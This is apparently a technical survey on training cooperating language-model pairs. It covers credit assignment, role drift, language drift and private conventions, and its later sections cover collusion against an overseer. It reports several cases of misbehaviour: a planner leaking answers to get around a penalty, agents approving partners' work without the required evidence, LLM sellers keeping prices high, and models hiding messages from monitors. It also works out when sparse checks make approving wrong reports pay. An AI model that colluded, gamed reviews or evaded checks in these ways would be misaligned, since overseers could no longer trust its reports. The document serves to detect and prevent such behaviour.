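A misleading plan can have a lot of influence without being useful, so a more direct test of usefulness is to remove one model and see whether the score falls. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* with a Thinker, which reasons about a problem, and a Solver, which reads that reasoning and answers. Removing the Thinker lowered MATH500 accuracy from 61.0% to 56.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen pair, from 53.4% to 52.0% for a Llama pair and from 77.6% to 76.0% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair.

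The last two differences are only seven and eight problems, which could mean that the Thinker's messages have little effect on the Solver's answers. They could also result from larger effects that mostly cancel out. For example, if the messages correct 40 answers and make 32 others wrong, the net gain is eight. A developer should therefore count the answers that change in each direction, and repeat the test with the message left in place to see how many change by chance.

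Li, Tian and colleagues also turn the removal test into a reward. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's score alone, so the Thinker gets nothing for a problem the Solver would have solved anyway. This reward raised MATH500 accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 points over a shared reward for all four models they tested with GRPO. However, it lowered the larger Qwen2.5 pair's accuracy on a 40-problem competition set from 57.5% to 45.0%.

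GRPO can undo this kind of credit. Suppose the pair scores 1, 1, 1 and 0 on four attempts, and the Solver alone would score 1 every time. Subtracting the Solver's score from the pair's gives credits of 0, 0, 0 and −1. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives each of the three redundant messages an advantage of 0.58, the same as under the shared reward. A developer would have to avoid subtracting each group's mean to preserve the zeros.

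*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) analyses another weakness of removing the plan. A solver that has always received a plan may do badly without one because the prompt looks unfamiliar. The fall in its score then reflects both the unfamiliar prompt and the loss of the plan, and more samples won't separate the two. Chen and colleagues instead replace the plan with another that the same model might have written, then rerun everything after it. If the solver's responses hardly change with the plan, it is ignoring the planner.

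Comparing alternative plans by rerunning the rest of the run works only if the developer can restore everything that affects it, including the results of any tools. It also takes many reruns. With four alternative plans, four reruns of each and a success rate of 50%, the paper's formula gives a standard error of 0.29 for the value of a single plan. That is too large to judge one plan, but an average over hundreds of problems is much more precise. In the paper's two-model test, rankings based on four reruns per message had a correlation of 0.69 with a more thorough reference, compared with a correlation of 0.29 for a model trained to predict the messages' values.

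### When the models change jobs

Both models can produce output without doing the jobs the developer intended. This happened when Wan and colleagues rewarded the planner for consistent answers from the solver instead of correct ones. The easiest way to make the solver's answers consistent is to give it the answer, and the planner began writing detailed solutions instead of plans, often including the final result. A penalty was supposed to prevent this, but it applied only to answers in the required final format, so the planner could avoid it by stating the result in ordinary text.

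The solver changed too. It often began with a sentence about going through the solution "to ensure clarity and correctness", and then checked the planner's work. Wan and colleagues found this wording 30 times as often in this solver as in one whose planner had been rewarded for correct answers. The two models had swapped roles, although their instructions had not changed.

It can be sensible for the planner to solve the problem and the solver to check the answer. Problems arise if the developer still thinks the planner is planning, or if the solver only sounds as though it is checking. Counting phrases that suggest checking can't distinguish real checks from habitual wording. A better test is to put a wrong answer into some of the planner's messages and count how often the solver corrects it.

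Counting how often each model states a final answer is also useful. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) did this for teams with a planner, an executor and a reviewer. Without role instructions or feedback, all three gave their own answer in 85% to almost 100% of first rounds. With role instructions, the figure was 0% to 24% under two strict definitions of an answer, but 33% to 89% under a loose one that counted any "therefore" or "= number". The developer should therefore settle on a definition before training starts, or a change in the count may mean very little.

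### When conversations collapse

Long conversations can also break down altogether. Some of Wan and colleagues' multi-turn runs ended in repetition or empty replies, though one that allowed up to 30 turns of 512 tokens each worked well, raising accuracy on the training problems from about 55% to 70%. When Zhang and colleagues trained *ReMA* themselves, the 7-billion-parameter model's reward fell to zero after about 150 steps, and the 3-billion-parameter model collapsed after only 20. Their repaired version stayed stable at both sizes, which suggests that laziness and collapse are connected, though the repairs changed several things at once.

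Wan and colleagues relate these failures to the "Echo Trap", in which a model's responses become more and more alike. Once the responses in a group all earn the same score, GRPO can no longer correct the model.

Data preparation can contribute to failure. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that when a single model was trained on multi-turn interactions, splitting each interaction into several examples made training collapse quickly. The examples from one interaction all began with the same long stretch of text, and keeping only one turn from each interaction solved the problem. Developers who train a pair of models often split conversations in the same way, which is easy to check.

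Collapse is easier to detect than laziness because empty replies, repeated phrases and sudden changes in length are visible in the transcripts. A rising share of groups with identical scores can also indicate collapse, but this share also rises when a pair masters its training problems, so it has to be read alongside accuracy.

### Drift from ordinary language

A reward for the right result does not directly reward the wording used to reach it. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues trained two models to bargain over how to divide books, hats and balls. When both learned from the value of their deals, their language moved away from English, so the researchers froze one of them. The frozen model had learned from human conversations, so if the other model's wording became too strange, the frozen model would not understand it and the deal would be worse.

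Freezing one model while the other trains limits language drift only within a phase. The learner has to remain understandable to its frozen partner, but the partner then trains in turn and adapts to the learner's slightly altered language. In the next phase, the learner has to be understandable only to this updated partner, so small changes can add up over many cycles. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference model limits the total drift.

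*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu et al., 2020) presents a method for reducing drift. It starts with a "student" model trained on human language and a copy of it, the "teacher". The teacher practises the task with its partner, then writes a limited set of examples for the student to imitate. A copy of the improved student becomes the next teacher, and the process repeats. The idea is that a student learning from few examples picks up regular patterns more easily than isolated quirks. In one test, one model translated French into English and another translated that English into German. Only the German earned a reward, so the English could drift. The method reduced drift and improved the final translations compared with the alternatives tested.

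Recent language models drift as well. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained three small models on school mathematics, either by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers or by imitation of written solutions. To measure drift, they cut off each model's reasoning at 10% intervals, from 0% to 90%. Three other models then read each fragment without the question and guessed the answer the original model would give. A guess counted as successful if it matched that answer, even if the answer was wrong. If the reasoning becomes harder for other models to follow, they should guess its conclusion less often.

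For Llama and Gemma, reasoning learned by reinforcement was harder to follow than reasoning learned by imitation, but for Qwen there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller explain that Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, whereas the other two had to find new ways of reasoning. However, imitation trains a model on clear, uniform solutions, so some of the gap may exist because imitation made reasoning easier to follow, not because reinforcement made it harder.

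They also prove that limiting drift always limits the highest reward a model can reach. The proof doesn't establish how much accuracy a developer would lose by keeping a pair's messages in plain English, because its definition of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model that uses exactly the same words but is right 99.9% of the time has a drift of 0.37 by this measure, just because it makes fewer mistakes.

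These experiments used single models, whose reasoning had no other reader during training. In a pair, the partner has to understand the messages, which should discourage complete nonsense but doesn't discourage a private language that only the two models understand.

### Conventions that only the trained partner understands

Language models do not seem to develop private conventions by default. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), GPT-5 agents described images to each other over several rounds. People who play such games shorten their descriptions, often by the second mention, and settle on names that suit their partner. The GPT-5 agents succeeded at the task without forming such conventions. But in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models prompted to invent more efficient descriptions developed ones that outsiders found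 hard to interpret. Neither experiment trained the models together, and joint training could encourage conventions without anyone asking for them.

Cross-play can reveal these conventions. The developer trains several pairs separately, using the same method but different random seeds, and then combines models from different pairs. Here is an invented example with three planners and three solvers.

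| | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planner 1 | 82% | 61% | 79% |
| Planner 2 | 58% | 84% | 60% |
| Planner 3 | 80% | 59% | 81% |

The models average 82% with the partners they trained with and 66% with the others. But models from the first and third pairs work almost perfectly with each other, so these pairs have probably learned the same convention, while the second pair has learned its own. The second pair's models are just as capable, since they earn the highest score in the table when they work together.

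A gap like this does little harm if the two models will always work together, but it matters if the developer wants to replace one of them or if a person has to read their messages. The gap may have a cause other than language, such as the overfitting to a fixed counterpart that Wang and colleagues describe in sales conversations.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) proposes a way to prevent arbitrary conventions. In its simplest example, two agents each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine and always earns 1. But if each pair settles on one of the nine at random, agents from different pairs match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average.

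Other-Play randomly relabels the nine identical levers for one agent during training. Aiming for any one of them then earns 0.11 on average, while the tenth lever earns 0.9 because its different payoff makes it recognisable under any labelling. Both agents therefore learn to choose the tenth lever, as would any other pair trained this way. Compared with agents that have settled on one of the identical levers, they earn 0.1 less with their own partner but nearly 0.8 more with a stranger.

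To use this method, the developer must know which differences are arbitrary. That is easy with identical levers but much harder with words. If a planner marks its plans with the labels X and Y, a developer can swap the labels at random before the solver reads them, without telling the planner. This prevents the labels from carrying a private meaning, but the models could still use a convention based on sentence length or the order of steps.

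Words should also make coordination easier, because their ordinary meanings give unfamiliar partners something in common. But *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models made poor use of these meanings and struggled to coordinate even in very simple tasks, largely because they reasoned badly about what their partner would believe. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) points out that these tests used an older generation of models, such as GPT-5.2, and argues that coding agents can coordinate with unfamiliar partners.

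Both papers study agents that meet without joint training, so they don't show how far a trained pair's conventions transfer. Sullivan and Koller come closer to testing this in a second version of their guessing test, where the readers were models trained by the same method from the same starting point but with different seeds. For Llama and Gemma, models trained by reinforcement learning followed each other less well than models trained by imitation, apparently because each run had drifted in its own direction. For Qwen, the reverse was true. A developer therefore can't assume that a second model with the same training will understand the first.

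### What to measure at each swap

Most of these tests need no further training, so a developer can run them whenever the learner changes. The test problems should stay the same throughout and be separate from the training problems. Each result is most useful when compared with the one from the previous swap, because a single test may not reveal a gradual decline. Full cross-play requires at least one more training run, but a version using saved copies of the pair takes less compute. If the new planner works well with the current solver but badly with the solver from two cycles ago, the pair's conventions may be changing.

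| Measurement | How to take it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the partner | Compare the pair's score with the downstream model's score alone, and count answers that change in each direction | The upstream model makes no difference, or spoils about as many answers as it rescues |
| Use of messages | Replace a message with another the same model might have written, and rerun the rest | The partner's response hardly changes |
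| Influence of each model | Hide each message in turn and compare the next-token probabilities | One model's influence falls towards zero while the other's grows |
| Division of work | Count how often each model states a final answer, using a fixed definition | The planner starts giving answers |
| Checking | Put wrong answers into some of the planner's messages | The solver repeats them |
| Health of conversations | Track empty replies, repetition, number of turns and groups with identical scores | Any of these rises sharply without a gain in accuracy |
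| Language | Ask outside models to guess the conclusion from part of the text | Their guesses get worse while the pair's score holds or improves |
| Private conventions | Combine each model with saved earlier partners and, if possible, partners from another run | The score falls much further than the new partner's ability would explain |

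## How training for cooperation can lead to collusion against an overseer

Training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, and two models can sometimes earn more by misleading their overseer together than by doing the job. They can therefore serve the overseer badly even if they divide their work sensibly and write in plain English.

### What counts as collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Collusion usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, often in breach of a law or rule, but the report explains why that meaning fits AI systems poorly. It is hard to attribute intent to a simple trading algorithm. The line between explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, in which they don't,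 may blur when systems exchange information in unfamiliar ways. The usual examples also involve competitors, but two models with the same goal can cooperate in unwanted ways too.

Auditing cooperating models for collusion, as *Colosseum* (2026) does, requires something observable to measure. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs pricing experiments and looks for prices that settle above the competitive level, whatever reasoning produced them. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that review each other's work, and calls an episode collusive if both agents accept without the evidence the rules require, even if both pieces of work are correct.

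| Definition | Intent | Communication | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretive cooperation at others' expense | Usually assumed | Not required | Someone else must lose |
| Unwanted cooperation between AI systems | Not required | Not required | The cooperation must be undesirable |
| Prices that settle above the competitive level | Not required | Not required | Customers must pay more |
| Mutual approval without the required evidence | Not required | Not required | Not required |

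For a trained pair, collusion is most usefully defined as coordination that harms the overseer and either raises the models' reward or serves another aim they share. Under this definition, the models can collude without secret messages or intent. Intent still matters, because a pair with an aim of its own might look for another way to pursue it after the developer corrects the reward.

Suppose one model writes reports and another approves or rejects them. If the reviewer finds mistakes and the writer corrects them, they are cooperating usefully. If both rely on the same outdated figure and let a wrong report through, they have made a shared error, which better information would fix. If the writer pads its reports because the overseer's scoring program gives longer ones higher scores, it is exploiting a flawed reward and would get the same reward with any other reviewer. The two models collude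 if the reviewer is rewarded for approving reports and so passes ones it could have identified as wrong, and the writer comes to depend on this.

### When approving a wrong report pays

Let the writer and the reviewer share a reward of 1 for each accepted report and 0 for each rejected one. Of the writer's reports, 40% are wrong, and the reviewer can tell which. The overseer checks a fraction s of the approved reports at random. If a check finds a wrong report, the pair receives −c instead of 1. Approving a wrong report therefore earns, on average,

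(1 − s) × 1 − s × c = 1 − s(1 + c).

Let s be the share of approved reports that the overseer checks, and c the penalty when it catches a wrong one. Rejecting a wrong report earns the pair 0, so approving it earns more on average whenever s is below 1/(1 + c). With a penalty of 4, the threshold is 20%. If the overseer checks 10% of approved reports, each wrong report that the reviewer approves earns the pair an average of 0.5. When 60% of reports are correct, always approving then earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 per report, compared with 0.6 for honest review. If the overseer checks 30%, an approved wrong report earns an average of −0.5, and always approving earns 0.4, which is less than honest review earns.

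The threshold depends on how the overseer applies the penalty. If the overseer let the pair keep its reward of 1 and then subtracted 4, the threshold would rise to 25%.

If the overseer checks 10% of reports and the reviewer approves everything, the overseer finds 4 of every 100 reports to be wrong and keeps the other 96, of which 36 (37.5%) are wrong. This is hardly better than having no reviewer. The two models can reach this outcome without communicating about it, because the reviewer only has to learn that approval earns more reward.

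### How the pair can improve while the overseer loses

Training the writer next can make matters worse. Suppose that in a fixed amount of time it can write either 10 careful reports, 4 of them wrong, or 15 hasty ones, 10 of them wrong. The overseer gains 1 from each correct report, loses 1 from each wrong report that goes unchecked, and neither gains nor loses from a wrong report it catches. As before, it checks 10% of approved reports.

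| Stage of training | Pair's reward | Overseer's outcome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start: careful writer, honest reviewer | 6 | 6 |
| After the reviewer's phase: careful writer, reviewer approves everything | 8 | 2.4 |
| After the writer's phase: hasty writer, reviewer approves everything | 10 | −4 |

Hasty writing would have earned the pair only 5 with an honest reviewer, so the writer had no reason to hurry until the reviewer changed. At the end, neither model can gain by changing alone. If the reviewer went back to reviewing honestly, the pair's reward would fall from 10 to 5, and if the writer went back to writing carefully, it would fall to 8.

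The pair's score never falls in either phase, so both phases meet the condition in the convergence argument, and training ends at an equilibrium. But the argument concerns only the score that the models receive, so guaranteed convergence doesn't protect the overseer, who would have been better off if training hadn't improved the pair's score at all.

More frequent checks would reverse the process. If the overseer checked 30% of approved reports, the hasty writer and the indiscriminate reviewer would earn 0. Training the reviewer would then restore honest review and raise the reward to 5, and training the writer next would restore careful writing and raise it to 6. The overseer's outcome would rise from −2 to 5 and then to 6.

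### Why a larger charge may not replace frequent checks

By the formula, an overseer who can check only 1% of approved reports could still make honesty the better-rewarded choice by setting the penalty above 99. GRPO can prevent this from working because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the reviewer judges the same wrong report eight times, rejecting it seven times and approving it once. If the overseer doesn't check the approval, its advantage is 2.65. If the overseer catches it, its advantage is −2.65, whether the penalty is 4 or 400. On average, training then reinforces the approval unless the overseer checks more than half of all approvals. With four approvals and four rejections, the overseer would still have to check about 25% of approvals, however large the penalty.

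Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation restores the original threshold, but rare checks are still a noisy signal. At a check rate of 1%, a batch with 32 approved wrong reports contains no check 72% of the time, so most updates reward approval and an occasional one punishes it severely.

A developer can check every report during training if the correct answers are already known. The danger of collusion is greatest when work is hard to verify, which is also when a second model's review would be most valuable.

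### Agents that approve work they have not checked

In experiments by Luo and colleagues, two copies of Qwen3.6-27B each complete a task and then review the other's work. They repeat this for ten episodes and remember the earlier ones. An agent may accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete log of how the partner did it. The logs usually run to between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, but each agent can send only about 1,000, so the rule always requires rejection. But an agent earns 10 points each time its verdict matches whether the work was correct. Since 87% of the work is correct, accepting earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3.

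In the first episode, no agent accepted without the log. Over all ten episodes, both agents accepted without it 65.0% of the time. With their weights fixed, the agents learned from their memory of the feedback, including private notes in which they often persuaded themselves to relax the rule. Training the weights on the same points would create the same incentive.

Luo and colleagues also calculate how large a penalty would be needed. Let a correct verdict earn 1 and a wrong one −1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting incorrect work. If the partner's work is correct with probability p, accepting blindly pays whenever

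λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

The penalty must exceed about 11 when p is 87%, and 196 when it is 99%. The incentive to approve everything grows here as the partner becomes more reliable, because the reward is for guessing correctly and approval becomes a safer guess. In the writer and reviewer example, that incentive grows when more reports are wrong.

The proposed remedy bases the reward for a verdict on whether the agent had the evidence for it. An agent without the log earns −1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting, while an agent with the log earns 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. After training on 192 interactions of six episodes each, mutual acceptance without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0% of episodes, while success on the agents' own tasks barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. In a version of the game that allowed longer messages, the trained agents still accepted 92.3% of the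 time when they received the complete log, so they had not simply learned to reject. The test covered only ten task sequences in one environment, and the method needs a reliable way to confirm that the evidence arrived.

It is debatable whether this behaviour is collusion. Accepting gets the highest reward whatever the partner does, so neither agent needs the other's help. The behaviour is therefore closer to two models separately exploiting the same flawed reward. The overseer's loss is also smaller than it appears from the 65.0%, because most of the accepted work was correct.

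*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested how much the behaviour depends on the reward and the partner. It used a similar game, saved each pair's history after their second mutual acceptance, and resumed the game from that point under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted without the required evidence.

| Condition after the habit had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
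|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rewards continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each such acceptance costs 10 points, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the penalty, accepting could never earn more than rejecting, yet the agents mostly kept accepting over the next four episodes, as they had learned to do under the old reward. Clearing their memory undid this, but a developer has no equivalent way to remove a habit that training has put into the weights.

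After Cahyono stopped the rewards and replaced one agent with a fresh copy, the remaining agent still accepted 73%, 99% and 56% of the time for the three models, in the order of the table. The fresh copy never accepted, so the habit belonged largely to the individual agent. The partner also had some influence, because GPT-6-Luna and Gemini had accepted more often with their former partners (88% and 100%).

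### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Pricing offers clearer evidence of coordination, because a seller who undercuts the others can usually profit at their expense. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. The sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it for a while, then all of them gradually returned to high prices.

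Repeated contact makes this possible. Suppose a seller earns 10 per period while prices are high, 16 in the period when it undercuts its rival, and 6 in every later period because the rival cuts its own price in response. With a discount of γ per period, staying with the high price is better if

10/(1 − γ) ≥ 16 + 6γ/(1 − γ),

which requires a γ of at least 0.6. A seller that cares less about the future takes the 16 and accepts the price war.

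Hammond and colleagues describe a case outside the laboratory, the German petrol market, where many stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with more than one. According to Keppo and colleagues, the same line of research found higher margins only where all local competitors had adopted algorithms. Coordination explains that pattern better than algorithms being good at setting prices does.

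Language models can do this without long training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that sellers run by language models also reached prices above the competitive level. The prompt's wording affected how high prices went, but they stayed above that level. When Keppo and colleagues told two agents based on DeepSeek-R1 to maximise long-term profit, prices settled about 22% above the competitive level. With two short-sighted agents, prices ended up close to the competitive level.

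High prices are not inevitable, however. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets in which the cheaper of two identical products wins every customer. They paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, and after 10 million periods prices were competitive in 25 of the 28 pairings. The clearest exception was an algorithm called UCB, which kept prices near the maximum when it faced a copy of itself. Language models that chose a price every period from the raw history also kept prices high when they faced copies of themselves. Other language models received summaries and, every 25 periods, chose a range of prices and a probability for each. Their prices moved towards the competitive level. The two arrangements differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

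A writer and reviewer with a shared reward can collude more easily than two sellers can. Neither gains by betraying the other, because whatever lowers one model's reward lowers the other's too. They can keep approving wrong reports without having to punish betrayal, value future rewards or interact repeatedly. Parties with different roles can also harm a third party. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which an online marketplace and its sellers independently learned complementary ways to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents.

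Rewarding the two models separately can give one a reason to defect. With a 10% check rate, the reviewer gives up 0.5 in reward each time it rejects a wrong report. A bonus of more than 0.5 for each such rejection would make honesty more rewarding than collusion. Prover–verifier games likewise reward the checker for accurate verdicts. But the overseer would need to find out which rejected reports were wrong, or the reviewer could earn bonuses by rejecting good ones.

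### Shared weights and learned judges

If the writer and reviewer use the same weights, learning that approval is rewarded can affect both roles at once. Models derived from the same base may also be better at predicting each other. Hammond and colleagues discuss how an agent facing a near-copy of itself might expect the copy to make the same choice, and therefore cooperate even in a single encounter. Two copies could coordinate this way without exchanging any message for the overseer to read. Models under training pressure have also learned to hide messages inside ordinary-looking text, so a conversation the overseer can read may still contain messages the overseer can't detect.

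A learned judge adds a weakness that both models can exploit. If it scores confident reports highly whether or not they are accurate, the writer can learn to sound confident and the reviewer can learn to pass confident reports, and each will seem to confirm the other's work. Zhang and colleagues blamed this kind of exploitation when training collapsed under a model that scored every turn. Training the judge further may correct the weakness if the overseer supplies independent answers. But if the judge receives a share of the pair's reward, it has the same incentive as the reviewer to approve wrong work.

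### Training models to cooperate when their interests differ

Separate rewards weaken the incentive to collude, but they can also destroy cooperation that everyone would welcome. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models on three games in which each player has its own reward. In one, Trust-and-Split, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, one player values a coin at 10 and the other at 1, but they have to talk to find out who values the coins more. If that player takes all ten, the players' average reward is 50. If both demand everything, each gets five coins and the average falls to 27.5.

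When each model learned by GRPO from its own reward, both became greedy and earned 27.5. When both learned from the sum of their rewards, they earned 49.9 with each other, but greedy players could exploit them, earning 50.6 while the cooperative models earned 17.5.

Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, which teaches a model to return good and bad treatment. It replaces the learner's advantage A with

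A + βγ × B × H.

The total is A + βγHB, where A is the learner's advantage from an action, B is the partner's advantage from the same action, and H is the sum of the learner's earlier advantages, with recent ones counting more. β sets how strongly the partner's advantage counts, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose an action hurts the learner a little and helps the partner a lot, so A is −0.5 and B is 2, and let βγ be 1. If the learner has been doing well and H is 0.5, the total is 0.5 and training reinforces the generous action. If H is −0.5, the total is −1.5 and training discourages it.

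Models trained this way earned 41.6 with each other. Against greedy players, they earned 26.2, while the greedy players earned 30.0. A new model trained against a frozen copy of one of them learned to cooperate. Another, trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, learned to exploit it, sometimes by lying about which player valued the coins more. Two of eight runs still produced greedy models. The successful runs used only Qwen2.5 models, and training broke down in all three attempts with an Olmo model.

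Everyone affected by these games is also a player, so a higher total reward is a good result. If there is an overseer outside the game, the same habit of returning good treatment could support collusion against the overseer. Calvano and colleagues' sellers punished a price cut and then returned to cooperation, much as Advantage Alignment's players treat a greedy partner. Piche and colleagues did not test their models as competing sellers, but a developer who wants models to cooperate should consider who else the cooperation affects.

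### Whether diversity can prevent collusion

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that designers can prevent collusion even among systems far more capable than people, because some arrangements make collusion fail. On this view, the fear that capable systems will always collude is no reason to give up on using them to check each other.

| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
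|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one refusal | The others can succeed without it | The whole scheme fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Communication | Free | Limited to a few channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible to the others | Made once, with little visibility |
| Knowledge | All know the situation and know that the others know it | Some lack important information |

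According to Drexler, practical designs already tend towards the right-hand column. Designers would naturally have several different systems propose answers, have others criticise them, and have each system work on separate questions without a memory of earlier ones. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler's later restatement, applies this to large projects. AI systems compete to propose and criticise plans, people choose between them, and separate systems carry out the chosen plans and monitor the work.

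A pair trained together on a shared reward falls mostly in the left-hand column. There are only two models, and they communicate freely, interact repeatedly and often start as copies of the same model. The one advantage is that a single refusal is enough to stop collusion, because a wrong report fails if the reviewer rejects it.

Adding reviewers helps only if they decide independently. Suppose every reviewer must approve a report, and each approves a wrong one 90% of the time. Two independent reviewers would let a wrong report through 81% of the time, and 20 would do so only 12% of the time. If all 20 were copies that always made the same choice, they would still let it through 90% of the time.

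Critics reply that systems much more capable than their designers would notice that they could all gain by cooperating and find a way to do so. Different goals would not prevent this, because systems with unrelated goals can still agree to divide the gains. Only exactly opposed goals would leave them nothing to agree on, and nobody knows how to set a trained model's goal that precisely. Critics also doubt that designers could restrict communication between models on the internet, or keep models ignorant when they have learned from much the same text.

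A defender can answer that this reasoning assumes every capable system is an agent with long-term plans, while a fixed model answering one question may have neither the memory nor the opportunity to carry out a bargain. Designers can also count several copies of a model as a single source of information, and rerun a system from a saved state to see whether its answer changes. Neither side has evidence from systems as capable as those they are arguing about. Someone could also accept that large, diverse groups can resist collusion and still doubt that an unrestricted pair would resist it as its members became more capable.

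Experiments with current models support part of Drexler's argument. In the simulated markets of Keppo and colleagues, two similar, patient agents set prices 22% above the competitive level. That figure fell to 10% when one agent was short-sighted and to 7% when one had less data about the market. Pairing a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one barely lowered it, to 21%, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. With more sellers, it rose to 36% for three, then fell to 11% for four and 3% for five.

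Cahyono likewise found that using a different model is not enough to prevent mutual approval. When a fresh agent from another developer's model replaced one of the two agents while rewards continued, mutual approval returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. The new agent had different weights but earned points in the same way. A developer who replaced the reviewer with another company's model, but still gave it a reward of 1 for every approved report, should expect a similar result.

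## How to test a trained pair for collusion

A test for collusion must show that the models coordinate, that they gain from it and that the overseer loses. A wrong report that gets past the reviewer is not enough to prove this. To attribute the collusion to joint training, the test must also show that models not trained together behave differently.

### Measuring harm as regret

*Colosseum* audits teams of language models that talk to each other before each one acts. It treats their task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which each agent controls certain decisions, each decision has a set of options, and functions score combinations of choices. The team should maximise the sum of these scores, which is called the cooperative objective.

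In this invented example, three agents must each take a different software task. The numbers are the points each agent would earn for the team.

| | Urgent repair | Tests | Documentation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent A | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Agent B | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent C | 8 | 2 | 1 |

The best assignment gives the repair to C, the tests to A and the documentation to B, for 17 points. If A and B agree that A will take the repair and B the tests, C is left with the documentation. A and B then earn 11 points together instead of 9, but the team's total falls to 12. The regret is the 5 points lost compared with the best assignment. The worst assignment earns 6 points, 11 fewer than the best, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the regret is 5/11, or 0.45.

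*Colosseum* counts a subgroup as collusive if its choices lower the team's score by at least a chosen amount. But A and B could also have reached this assignment by misjudging C's skills, so regret measures the harm without showing its cause. When the best score is unknown, as it often is in practice, the researchers instead compare the team's score with its score under normal conditions.

To represent a secondary aim, they suppose that each member of the subgroup maximises

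(1 − λ) × the team's objective + λ × the subgroup's objective.

If the subgroup's objective is the points that A and B earn together, the best assignment for the team is worth 17 − 8λ to them, and their private arrangement is worth 12 − λ. They prefer the private arrangement once λ exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. Real models don't calculate λ, so the researchers add an instruction to two agents' prompts, such as to maximise their joint reward, and see how much their behaviour changes.

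Another measure, the coalition advantage, shows who loses out. It is the average amount that agents outside the subgroup could each have gained by changing only their own choice, minus the same average for members. If outsiders could each have gained 3 points and members 1, the advantage is 2. In the example above it would be zero, because the better tasks are taken and C has nothing to switch to, so a developer should also look at the team's total regret.

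The researchers score messages separately, because agents can plan to collude and fail, or gain at others' expense without discussing it. GPT-5.4 rates the evidence of collusion in the messages from 0 to 5. On 36 transcripts, its ratings matched the consensus of human raters about as well as an individual rater's did.

### When talk and action disagree

The main experiment covered 19 models and compared a team in which two agents had a private channel with the same team without one. The two agents had no secondary aim in one condition and were prompted to maximise their joint reward in the other.

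| Change after adding the private channel | No secondary aim | Secondary aim |
|---|---:|---:|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose message score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The 11 models in the first column are weak evidence that ordinary models collude when they can talk privately, since chance would produce nine or ten. On average, the private channel raised the advantage by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. It did raise the message score, by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71, but some of that talk looks like useful planning, such as one agent's suggestion that the two avoid duplicating work. The channel also let the agents communicate more, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of secrecy.

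The researchers repeated the test with GPT-4.1-mini on 50 random seeds and found a gain in advantage of 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They had picked this model because its first result was high, so the finding needs a fresh test.

Some agents colluded only "on paper". Two copies of Kimi-K2-Instruct planned to favour themselves but then passed over choices that would have benefited them more, even when they acted first. When colluding agents tried to persuade the others by claiming authority over them or offering to trade favours, they sometimes all went for the same task, which more than doubled their own regret in the worst cases.

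A simulated hospital produced the opposite mismatch, in which the team's results looked normal while a subgroup gained. In this task, departments schedule patients and one agent distributes supplies. When the subgroup included the supply agent and was told to benefit covertly, the team's regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as without collusion, but the subgroup usually gained an advantage over the others. Subgroups made up only of departments mostly failed to gain an advantage because they controlled too little.

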